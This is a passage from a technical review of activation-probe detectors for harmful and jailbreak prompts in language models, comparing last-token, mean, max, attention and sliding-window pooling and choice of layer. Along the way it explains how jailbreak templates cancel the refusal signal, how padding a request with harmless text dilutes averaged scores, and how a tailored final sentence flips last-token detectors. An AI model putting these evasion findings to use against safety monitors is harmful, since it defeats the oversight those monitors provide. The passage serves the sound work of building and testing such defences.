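The probes were trained only on final tokens, which may be why they score so many earlier tokens as harmful. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar problem with other concepts, including sentiment and truthfulness. In all six comparisons, directions fitted at the last token did worse when scored by the maximum over all tokens instead of at the last token, losing up to 0.10 AUROC. Doda's 100% false-alarm rate therefore applies to a last-token probe reused at other positions. Llorente-Saguer's probes, trained with max pooling, still caught most plain harmful requests at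 a 1% false-positive rate on a test that included XSTest.

### How a template can weaken the signal

Each attention step has several attention heads that work in parallel. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured how much individual heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B add to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. It used pairs of prompts where the model refused the plain request but answered its jailbreak version.

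Under attack, some heads, mostly in early layers, added much less to the refusal direction, while others, mostly in middle layers, added more. Yin and colleagues then split each head's contribution by the token it came from. The words of the harmful request contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The words of the jailbreak template caused the difference, pushing the typical early head about 1.5 standard deviations below its level on benign prompts and the typical middle-layer head about 1.5 above. This suggests that the request still affects the final token, but the template adds its own contribution, which cancels part of the refusal signal. Optimised suffixes may work partly by reducing attention to the harmful request, since *Attention Slipping* (2025) found that this attention drops as the attack proceeds.

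If so, the last token may still contain usable evidence that Doda's probes did not learn to detect. In Llama 2, the average size of the middle-layer heads' contributions was 0.222 under successful attacks and 0.397 for the plain requests, so the signal was weaker but still present. However, these contributions were measured along the refusal direction, and Zhao and colleagues find that harmfulness shows most clearly at the last instruction token. The sample was also small, since only 176 attacks on Llama 3 and 378 on Llama 2, out of about 10,000, met the conditions.

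In other kinds of model, the last token can be a poor place to detect harmful content, even in plain requests. Mamba is a language model that has no attention and instead passes a fixed-size state from token to token. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared simple probes on Mamba's vectors for 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.718 on the final token's vector and 0.998 on the average of all tokens' vectors.

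### A model of the whole token sequence

Doda also built a detector that uses the activations of all the user's tokens in order. It has three steps:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 64 directions along which the activations of the training prompts vary most. Each token's vector then becomes 64 numbers, its coordinates along those directions.
2. Doda fits two hidden Markov models, one to the plain harmful training prompts and one to the benign ones. Each assumes that a prompt is always in one of two unobserved states. A state has its own typical vector and spread, and at every token there is a fixed probability of staying in it or switching to the other.
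3. For a new prompt, the detector calculates how probable its sequence of vectors is under each model and compares the two.

With *z*₁ to *z*_T for the reduced vectors of a prompt's *T* user tokens, the score is

*s* = (1/*T*) [log *p*_harmful(*z*₁, …, *z*_T) − log *p*_benign(*z*₁, …, *z*_T)]

If a 50-token prompt has a log-probability of −9,000 under the harmful model and −9,010 under the benign one, it scores 10/50 = 0.2. Dividing by *T* prevents a prompt from getting a large score just by being long. Doda chose the threshold that best separated the plain training prompts and did not adjust it on jailbreaks or XSTest.

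| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks flagged | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Last-token probe's misses recovered | 236 of 250 | 106 of 118 | 310 of 328 |
| XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The detector caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms than the last-token probe, although both were trained only on plain prompts. The 64 PCA directions also contain more of the difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts (11.5% on Llama, 29.2% on Mistral and 33.7% on OLMo3). This comparison is fairer than the 96% to 98% figure on its own because both subspaces have 64 dimensions.

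Why the detector works is less clear. The jailbreaks are harmful requests wrapped in a template and the XSTest prompts are bare questions, so the detector may partly be responding to the templates. Harmless requests in the same templates would again be the natural test. Doda checked whether the detector's score follows length and found rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.48 within each set of prompts, but this check does not cover differences between the sets. Doda also does not compare the detector with one that averages over the tokens, so the gain may come from using more tokens rather than from following how they change. Doda presents the detector as a diagnostic tool and leaves length-controlled jailbreaks to future work.

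### Changes in predictive entropy across tokens

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, followed a different quantity from token to token, the model's uncertainty about the next word. A model normally makes this prediction from the last layer's vector, which it multiplies by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. They applied the same matrix to the vectors of eight evenly spaced layers, a technique called the logit lens. Each vector then gives a probability *p*(*v*) for every possible next token *v*, and the entropy of these probabilities is

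*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Calculating it at every position gives one sequence of entropies per layer.

They took two kinds of features from these sequences. Static features, such as the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation, ignore the order of the tokens. Dynamic features measure a trend. Monotonicity is the share of token-to-token steps where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Kendall's τ compares entropy at every pair of positions and runs from −1, if entropy always falls, to 1, if it always rises.

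Suppose a five-token prompt has entropies of 6, 5, 4.5, 4.8 and 3, and that entropy typically falls in harmful prompts. Three of the four steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.75. Entropy is lower at the later position in nine of the ten pairs, so τ is −0.8. Reversing the order would change monotonicity to 0.25 and τ to 0.8, but the mean would still be 4.66, so an average over the prompt cannot detect the trend.

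The next table gives AUROCs for separating AdvBench requests from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, at a relative depth of about 0.69.

| Feature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

Monotonicity averaged 0.941 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.759 on Gemma across six pairings of harmful and benign sets. Nikolenko and colleagues needed no classifier, but they used held-out data to find which direction of entropy change is typical of harm. Entropy tends to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma.

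The paper attributes the weakness of the mean to its dependence on each model's vocabulary, size and training. This explains why the mean is inconsistent between models, but not why it works poorly within one, since each AUROC is calculated from prompts given to the same model. A better explanation for the poor results within a model is that averaging discards order. The mean still did well in the last layer, where mean entropy reached an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen3, against 0.865 and 0.929 for monotonicity. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the appendix that reports them appears to score each feature in whichever direction worked better.

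The paper is subtitled "Detecting Jailbreaks from Entropy Dynamics", but its harmful prompts are requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT without jailbreak templates. The results therefore don't show whether the entropy trend would hold for the templates on which Doda's last-token probes failed. Nikolenko and colleagues also acknowledge that length affects entropy, but they did not compare their features with a detector based on length or vocabulary.

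Nikolenko and colleagues also tried a harder benign set, the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones in topic and wording. One of them asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Monotonicity's average AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen3 and 0.436 on Gemma. These are all below chance, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful.

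## Averages, maxima and learned weights over all tokens

A detector that uses every token must turn a list of vectors, whose length varies by prompt, into one score. Doda did this with a model of the whole sequence, and Nikolenko and colleagues measured trends from one token to the next. Most detectors use a simpler pooling rule, which averages the tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, or weights some tokens more than others.

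### The pooling rules

Let *x*ₜ be the activation of token *t* at the chosen layer, in a prompt of *T* tokens. A linear probe with weights *w* gives each token a score, *s*ₜ = *w* · *x*ₜ, and the pooling rule combines these into the prompt's score *S*. Five rules are common:

- Mean pooling takes the average: *S* = (1/*T*) Σ *s*ₜ.
- Max pooling keeps the highest score: *S* = max *s*ₜ.
- Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count most: *S* = Σ *a*ₜ*s*ₜ, where *a*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).
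- Attention pooling uses the same sum, but computes the weights from a second learned vector *q*: *a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *x*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *x*ⱼ). Here *q* determines how much a token counts and *w* determines what it contributes.
- Sliding-window pooling averages each run of *M* neighbouring scores and keeps the highest average: *S* = max *m*ₜ, where *m*ₜ = (1/*M*)(*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … ) over the last *M* tokens.

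Suppose a harmful prompt of 400 tokens contains a 20-token request. Each token in the request scores 4, and every other token scores 0. A harmless prompt of the same length contains one dangerous-looking word that scores 5, and its other tokens score 0.

| Rule | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Softmax | 2.97 | 1.36 |
| Sliding window of 16 tokens | 4.00 | 0.31 |

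Max pooling ranks the harmless prompt above the harmful one because of a single high-scoring word. Mean pooling ranks them correctly, but the gap is only 0.19, and differences in topic or style between prompts could easily hide it. The sliding window does best here because the harmful request fills a whole window, while the harmless prompt has only one high-scoring word. It would do worse if the words that reveal a harmful request were scattered through the text.

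### Averaging vectors and averaging scores

For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether the detector averages the vectors and scores the result, or scores each token and averages the scores:

*w* · [(1/*T*) Σ *x*ₜ] = (1/*T*) Σ (*w* · *x*ₜ)

With max pooling, the order of scoring and pooling matters. Some detectors score each token and keep the largest score, while others take the largest value in each entry across tokens and score the resulting vector. For two tokens with vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) and probe weights (1, 1), the first method gives 5. The second gives 10 because it scores (5, 5), a vector that neither token has.

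The order also matters for an anomaly score that measures distance. Let *μ* be the average benign vector and *x̄* the average of the prompt's own vectors. The distance of the average is then at most the average distance:

‖*x̄* − *μ*‖ ≤ (1/*T*) Σ ‖*x*ₜ − *μ*‖

If one token lies 3 units to one side of *μ* and another lies 3 units to the opposite side, their average is exactly *μ*. The distance of the average is 0, but the average distance is 3. For squared distances, the size of the gap is known:

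(1/*T*) Σ ‖*x*ₜ − *μ*‖² = ‖*x̄* − *μ*‖² + (1/*T*) Σ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̄*‖²

The last term measures how much the prompt's token vectors differ from one another. It is large even in harmless prompts, since a comma and a noun have very different vectors. The average of the tokens' distances therefore partly measures how varied the wording is. The distance of the average vector avoids this, but it can be small for a prompt with unusual tokens if their vectors cancel out.

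### Dilution and prompt length

If *k* of a prompt's *T* tokens shift by an amount *δ* and the rest stay the same, the mean shifts by (*k*/*T*)*δ*. Twenty harmful tokens therefore move the mean by 5% of their own shift in a 400-token prompt and by 0.5% in a 4,000-token prompt. An attacker can shrink the shift in the mean by pasting harmless text around the request.

The mean score also varies more among short benign prompts than among long ones. If token scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean would have a standard deviation of 0.32 across 10-token prompts and 0.05 across 400-token prompts. If the 20 harmful tokens in a 400-token prompt each shift by 4, the mean shifts by 0.2, which is four standard deviations for 400-token prompts but less than one for 10-token prompts. A single threshold high enough to avoid flagging short benign prompts may therefore miss the long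 harmful one. In real prompts, topic and style shift many token scores together, so the spread shrinks more slowly with length than in this example.

Prompt length also affects an average because template tokens make up a larger share of short prompts. In the question about the capital of France, 10 of the 17 tokens belong to the chat template, so a mean over the whole prompt would mostly reflect the template. With a 400-token request, the template would make up only 10 of 410 tokens. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in one of their training sets and diluted the pooled signal, so they excluded those tokens.

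Max pooling is sensitive to length in a different way, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. If each token in a harmless prompt had a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the detector would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless 100-token prompts and 63% of harmless 1,000-token prompts.

### The first token's outsized activations

In the middle layers of many models, the first token's vector becomes far longer than the others, often ten or more times as long, and a few of its entries account for most of the extra length. A common explanation is that each attention head has to spread a fixed total weight over the available tokens, and when none of them is relevant, it tends to put most of the weight on the first one.

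The first token's vector is useless for detection because it is the same in every Llama prompt. The token is always the same start-of-text marker, and it can attend only to itself. Its vector can still distort a pooled score badly. If ordinary vectors have a length of 10 and the first has a length of 500, the first token contributes a vector of length 25 to the mean of a 20-token prompt, but one of length 1.25 to the mean of a 400-token prompt. A distance score computed from these means would depend largely on the number of tokens in the prompt. With max pooling, the first token might have the highest score in every prompt, and all prompts would then score the same.

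Detectors therefore usually leave out the first token, or all the special tokens, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* does. Some models also produce outsized vectors at an early full stop or line break, so excluding the first token is not always enough. A supervised probe can learn to give the affected entries little weight, but a plain distance weights all entries equally. Scaling every vector to the same length before averaging reduces the effect of the outsized ones.

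### Pooling compared with the last token

Four studies from 2026 compare pooling rules with the last token on the same texts. None of the comparisons uses jailbreak prompts, but their tasks differ in where the evidence appears in the text, which helps explain when pooling is useful.

One clear case against pooling comes from Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* They built a detector of rule violations from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. Each text combined a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data, with a case that either followed or broke it. The detector scored a text along the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts. Across 20 regulatory domains, the AUROC averaged 0.952 at the last token. Pooling lowered it by the following amounts:

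| Pooling rule | AUROC | Change from the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 | −0.099 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.885 | −0.067 |
| Mean over the response tokens | 0.932 | −0.020 |

The loss from averaging over all tokens was statistically significant in 15 of the 20 domains. Dilution by uninformative tokens probably explains much of it. Sadhu and colleagues also found that deleting the rule or swapping it for another left the detector's accuracy unchanged, so the rule's tokens could add little but noise to an average. The much smaller loss from averaging over the response alone fits this explanation.

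The last token did well partly because the texts ended with the case. When Sadhu and colleagues reordered them to end with the rule, the AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a text made the detector clear 72.4% of the violations it had caught. Adding a sentence that suggested the opposite verdict to the beginning made almost no difference. A word-count classifier, which uses the whole text, changed its verdict on only 3.4% when the compliant sentence was added. Someone writing a jailbreak prompt can choose how it ends, so this weakness matters more for jailbreak detection than the 0.099 advantage on unaltered texts. Chat-template tokens at the end might reduce the problem, but they also draw on whatever the user wrote last.

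*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which found that the maximum over tokens always did worse than the last token when the direction was fitted at the last token, also tested mean pooling on truthfulness and sentiment. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 8 to 12 billion parameters. The paper fitted a new direction to the averaged vectors, which makes the comparison fairer, and the differences were much smaller. Compared with the last token, the mean lost 0.007 to 0.016 AUROC on truthfulness and gained 0.006 to 0.015 on sentiment. Only two of the losses, and none of the gains, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaging does little harm on sentiment because sentiment is spread through a whole review. Scoring by the maximum with a direction fitted to averaged vectors never beat the last token either. The paper did not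 fit a direction to all the individual tokens, or train a probe with the maximum as part of its objective, so its results are weak evidence about max pooling done properly.

Bajwa and Poesio also found that the best rule depended on the task. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, where bad advice could do serious harm. They compared the last token, the mean and attention pooling on data that differed from the training data. On 2,984 real conversations labelled for high stakes, the probes that used every token reached an AUROC of 0.737 to 0.774, compared with 0.686 and 0.687 for the two last-token probes. Details anywhere in a conversation can make it high-stakes, which favours pooling.

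For sycophancy, the order was reversed. A last-token probe did best on new examples, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes did worst. The assistant's replies followed a fixed sentence pattern and usually differed only in the last word, which either repeated the user's mistaken belief or corrected it. Attention pooling stayed close to the last-token probes because it could learn which token mattered. In one example, it gave 38% of its weight to the word that repeated the user's claim. Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer by how well a mean-pooled direction worked there, which should have favoured mean pooling, so the last-token probe's better result on sycophancy is fairly convincing.

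In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) found that max pooling gave the best probes for two of three topics. They classified sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 labelled sentences per topic. They trained probes on almost every layer of four models and combined the layers' scores. The best environmental probe used the last token and had an accuracy of 0.951. The best probes for the other two topics used max pooling and had accuracies of 0.922 and 0.864. A sentence may count as social because of a single phrase, so a maximum is a reasonable choice here. These results are weak evidence for max pooling, because each is the best of 12 combinations of model and pooling rule, and the confidence intervals, about ±0.01, are larger than the gaps between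 the four models.

In a second experiment in the same study, Hazenoot and colleagues made ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about a topic, and checked whether each probe's score rose with that number. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean-pooled probes, and 0.61 to 0.89 for probes with whichever pooling rule had classified single sentences best. The mean is therefore a good estimate of how much of a text is about a topic. A jailbreak detector, however, usually has to detect any harmful request at all, even a short one in a long prompt.

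### The Gemini probes and long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested pooling rules for use in a real service. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used probes because running a second language model on every message is expensive, and they estimate that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much.

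They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on very different ones. To make long attacks, they placed a harmful request before, after or between code repositories, which gave prompts of up to about a million tokens. A 20-token request makes up about 0.002% of a prompt that long. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table gives the percentage of errors for some of the rules.

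| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Maximum for each head, summed | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
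| Attention within 10-token windows, best window kept | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The moving average in the second row weights recent tokens more heavily: *e*ₜ = *αs*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*e*ₜ₋₁, with *α* = 0.5. The attention probes pass each activation through a small neural network and add together the results of several heads, each with its own *q* and *w*. The probe in the fifth row also has several heads, but takes each head's highest score instead of a weighted average.

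Mean pooling missed almost every long attack, as the dilution calculation predicts. It also missed 70.5% of short prompts altered with published jailbreak methods, while attention pooling missed 2.4%. Some of that gap may arise because the mean-pooled probe is also linear, but the text that these methods add to a request probably diluted the mean too. These error rates were all measured with a single threshold per probe. A mean-pooled probe might score long attacks above long harmless prompts and still miss them, because all long prompts score low. A service would then need a different threshold for each length.

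Learned weights alone did not solve the problem. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long ordinary prompts and missed 87.9% of the long attacks, although they write that attention pooling overtriggers on long contexts. The probe's weights must sum to 1, so a million harmless tokens with small weights can together outweigh a short harmful passage. In the softmax example above, increasing the harmless tokens from 380 to 100,000 would lower the harmful prompt's score from 2.97 to about 0.04, while the sliding window's score would stay at 4.

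Taking the maximum prevents this but causes more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling, then replaced the weighted average with a maximum at test time. The probe caught every long attack but flagged 44.0% of the long ordinary prompts. Training with the maximum in place reduced this rate to 7.8%. Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum reduced it to 1.2%, and they selected this version. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about equally well overall but cost 22 times as much to train.

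The selected probe was still fragile when the type of attack changed, missing 26.3% of attacks that built up gradually over several turns and 42.5% of requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini, and recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The study didn't include a last-token probe, so it can't show whether pooling was better than using the last token alone on these prompts.

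### Sliding windows and segment-level coherence

Anthropic also developed a sliding-window probe for a defence meant for production use. It monitors whole exchanges as the model writes its reply, so it needs an up-to-date score at every token. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which averages its scores over the last 16 tokens to smooth out brief spikes. The training labels apply only to whole exchanges, so during training the probe combines the window scores by softmax pooling, and the loss compares the result with the label. In use, it smooths the window scores with a moving average as new tokens arrive.

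He and colleagues argue that this still gives too much influence to a few high-scoring words. In biology and chemistry, researchers with legitimate questions use the same terms as people trying to make weapons. To reduce false alarms, He and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They replaced softmax pooling with the average of the eight highest-scoring windows:

*S* = (1/*K*) Σ *m*ₜ over the *K* highest windows, with *K* = 8

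They also added a penalty for uneven scores in benign exchanges:

*V* = Σ *p*ₜ(*m*ₜ − *m̄*)² / Σ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the window's score, and *m̄* is the average window score under those weights. The penalty applies only to harmless conversations, where it discourages the probe from scoring one passage much higher than the rest. In harmful exchanges the evidence may be in separate passages, and adding the penalty there generally made results worse.

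Requiring eight windows does little to protect against isolated high-scoring words, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One such word raises the average of 16 windows, and all eight of the highest may contain it. Any protection must come mostly from what the probe learns during training and from the variance penalty.

The method improved detection at low false-alarm rates. On the biology tests, the TPR at 1% FPR rose by about 36% relative to strong streaming baselines. Where the baseline had an AUROC of 0.974, the method raised it to only about 0.982, so AUROC would show almost none of the practical gain. On the chemistry tests, He and colleagues separated the effects of the eight-window average and the penalty, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average raised the score from 78.9% to 81.0%, and adding the penalty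 raised it to 81.7%, but repeated runs differed by one to three percentage points. The gains on Qwen3-8B were similar, and its runs differed by less than a point.

The gains were small on a more general set of high-stakes conversations, where the method trailed the best baseline by up to 1.4 points. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges. He and colleagues think the shorter texts and less precise labels both contributed. They also acknowledge that the probe still raises false alarms in long expert discussions full of technical terms.

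### Which rule suits which prompt

The last token is the natural choice when a prompt's meaning depends on how it ends, or when the prompt is short enough for attention to carry the evidence to the end. It is risky when an attacker controls the ending. Mean pooling suits texts of similar length with evidence spread evenly through them. Persuasive rewording might fit this description, because the argument runs through the whole prompt, but none of these studies tested mean pooling on it.

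Max pooling should do best on short prompts where one word or phrase is enough to classify the prompt. It beat the last token in Llorente-Saguer's test on plain requests without a template. It needs a probe trained for max pooling, since Doda's last-token probes flagged every XSTest prompt when scored by the maximum. Attention pooling can learn where the evidence usually appears, as it did for sycophancy, but its weights may fail on prompts much longer than those in training. It also needs labelled harmful examples, so an anomaly score fitted only on benign prompts has to use a fixed pooling rule.

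Sliding windows should work best when a harmful request appears as a continuous passage in a longer text. This is the case for the jailbreak templates in which Doda found the request word for word, and for the requests that Kramár and colleagues hid among code. But the requests rewritten as stories may contain no short passage that is harmful on its own. The Gemini probes missed many of these stories with every pooling rule, except in versions that also flagged many harmless conversations.

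## What early, middle and late layers reveal

Even if a detector always reads the last token of a prompt, its designers must still choose a layer, and the models in the studies below have between 16 and 80 layers. Researchers usually compare layers by training a separate classifier at each one and plotting its accuracy against depth. Many conclude that the middle layers work best, but few define "middle". A workable definition is between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the model, or about layers 11 to 21 in a 32-layer model.

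### The 2024 studies

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained two simple classifiers at every layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers used the vector at the last position of the prompt to separate harmful requests from normal ones. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it and passed 95% within a few more layers. Base models did about as well as chat models. This suggests a detector could read almost any layer after the first few.

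The test was easy because benchmark requests and prompts written by a language model can differ in style and topic as well as in harmfulness. Zhou and colleagues argue that the near-chance result before the first layer shows that their classifiers cannot overfit. But with a chat template, the last token is the same in every prompt, so no classifier could beat chance before the first layer, however much the users' texts differed.

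The classifiers also had to tell three groups apart: normal prompts, plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts made with three attack methods. After six layers, both classifiers were at least 97.1% accurate in all ten chat models, where chance is one-third. The small neural network reached that figure after a single layer. It seems unlikely that one layer is enough to work out what a disguised request is asking for. The training data included examples of all three attacks, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the optimised strings and story templates. The test stopped at the sixth layer, so it can't show whether later layers do better.

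Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, located the change further into the model. They put 100 normal and 100 harmful questions into the same template and recorded the vector of the last template token at every layer. Using 500 random pairs, they then compared the average angle between a normal and a harmful question with the average angle between two normal questions at each layer. In all four chat models they tested, the two angles were almost the same in the first few layers. A gap opened in the middle layers, widened quickly and then levelled off.

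To find the layers responsible, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. Llama 2 7B normally refused 169 of them. Multiplying the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 raised this to 297, more than any other range they tried. Phi-3-mini normally refused 270, and multiplying the weights of layers 11 to 15 by 0.8 lowered this to 149. Both models have 32 layers, so these "safety layers" lie at relative depths of 0.19 to 0.44 in Llama 2 7B and 0.34 to 0.47 in Phi-3-mini.

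These results, often cited for the importance of the middle layers, concern where the model's weights affect refusal. A detector can read from other layers. At layer 25, it can still use what layers 6 to 14 add to the residual stream, unless later layers cancel it. The gap between the angles levelled off instead of closing, which suggests that plain harmful questions remain distinguishable in the late layers.

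Li and colleagues found no gap at any layer in the base versions of the models and concluded that base models can't distinguish harmful questions from normal ones. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose classifiers worked well on base models and in early layers, but a classifier is more sensitive than a comparison of angles. Suppose the vectors of normal questions have length 100, any two of them are 20° apart, and harmful questions have an extra component of length 3 in a direction that normal questions barely use. A classifier trained on labeled questions can find that direction and separate the groups almost perfectly. Yet the angle between a normal and a harmful question would be about 20.07° instead of 20°, a difference too small to notice on a plot. The lack of a gap therefore means that harmfulness is a small part of the vector in base models and early layers, but a supervised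 probe may still detect it there.

### EEG-Defender

Neither of these studies trained a detector on ordinary harmful requests and then tested it on jailbreak prompts. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) did this in *EEG-Defender*, at every layer of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chat model with weak safety training. They started with the ToxicChat training set of 5,082 prompts from real conversations, 384 of them harmful. For each model, they kept only the harmful prompts that it refused, 302 for Llama 2 and 140 for Vicuna. They then trained two classifiers per layer to separate the refused prompts from the benign ones. One was a small neural network, and the other assigned a prompt to whichever group's average vector was closer in direction. They tested the classifiers on jailbreak prompts that the models had not refused.

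In both models, the classifiers recognised more than 80% of these jailbreaks up to layer 12, a relative depth of 0.38, and did worse in later layers. A smaller experiment with 60 prompts of each kind showed the same pattern. At layer 6, the vectors of successful jailbreaks lay close to those of plain harmful requests. They were slightly closer to those of benign prompts by layer 12 and much closer by layers 28 and 32.

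The fall in the later layers is partly due to the experiment's design. The model refused every harmful training prompt and accepted every test jailbreak. In a late layer, the vector is close to determining the first word of the reply, so an accepted jailbreak's vector is bound to be nearer to those of the benign prompts. This is still the relevant comparison for a developer, who mainly needs to catch accepted jailbreaks.

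The early-layer accuracy is harder to interpret because it is measured on jailbreak prompts alone, so a classifier that flagged every long or unusual prompt would also score well. The complete defence counts how many of the early and middle layers classify a prompt as harmful, and refuses when the count passes a threshold. Zhao, Dou and Huang report that it cut the success rate of ten jailbreak methods by about 85%, compared with about 50% for earlier defences, with little effect on ordinary use. The result on ordinary use is for the combined vote and doesn't show the false-alarm rate of any single layer.

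### Rising accuracy in NeuroBreak

A year later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite trend in *NeuroBreak*. Their software, which helps security researchers see how a jailbreak develops inside a model, includes a linear probe at every layer. They trained the probes on 3,600 prompts from a version of the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark that contains jailbreak attacks, and tested them on another 400. Accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in the later ones. They conclude that early layers capture little of the meaning and that deeper layers separate harmful content well.

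The contradiction with EEG-Defender may arise because the two classifiers predict different things. The prompts in the NeuroBreak test were attacks, and the software uses its probe to separate successful attacks from failed ones. If the probe was trained on the same distinction, it was predicting whether the model would comply. A late layer should be best at this for the same reason that it is worst at recognising a successful jailbreak as harmful.

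A security researcher used the software in a case study of how Llama 3 8B processes prompts from AutoDAN, an automated method that wraps requests in fluent text. Successful and failed attacks looked alike in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers and were clearly separated at the last layer. The researcher picked out layer 11, at a relative depth of 0.34, as a decision point. The case study covered one session and one attack method, so it illustrates the trend but can't confirm it.

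### GPT-J and Mamba-2

In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) found that the best depth also depends on which part of a layer the detector uses. They tested GPT-J, an open base model with 28 layers, and Mamba-2, which has 64 layers and no attention. In GPT-J, they compared the output of the attention step with that of the whole layer. In Mamba-2, they compared the output of the mixer, which replaces attention, with that of the block around it.

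Their detector uses all the tokens. At one layer, each prompt gives a table of numbers with a row for each token and a column for each entry of the vector. Stacking the tables of *K* prompts makes a three-dimensional block **X**, which a method called CP decomposition approximates as a sum of *R* simple patterns:

**X** ≈ Σ **a**ᵣ ∘ **b**ᵣ ∘ **c**ᵣ

Each pattern combines a profile over tokens (**a**ᵣ), a profile over vector entries (**b**ᵣ) and a list of *K* numbers (**c**ᵣ) for how strongly each prompt shows the pattern. This reduces each prompt to *R* numbers, which go into an ordinary classifier. The table gives the highest F1 score among four classifiers at each depth. F1 combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, and 100 is perfect.

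| Component | Early layers | Middle layers | Last two or three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, attention output | 84.5 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J, layer output | 70.1 | 76.2 | 93.3 |
| Mamba-2, mixer output | 79.0 | 94.2 | 81.5 |
| Mamba-2, block output | 77.2 | 86.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-J's layer output, which corresponds most closely to the residual stream, revealed jailbreak attempts poorly at every layer except the last. Mamba-2's mixer revealed them best at layers 31 and 32, halfway through the model. Separate studies of these two components would therefore have reached different conclusions about which depth works best.

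Kadali and Papalexakis call their findings preliminary. They used only 240 prompts for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2, so gaps of two or three points in the table mean little. The result for GPT-J's attention output also depends on one classifier, a random forest, because the other three scored exactly 77.1 in 13 of their 18 tests regardless of the layer. The jump at GPT-J's last layer is more reliable, since all four classifiers scored above 90 there and none scored above 80 at the layer before. Kadali and Papalexakis tested only two layers at each of the three depths, so they may have missed a better one.

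### Topic and harm at layers 8 and 16

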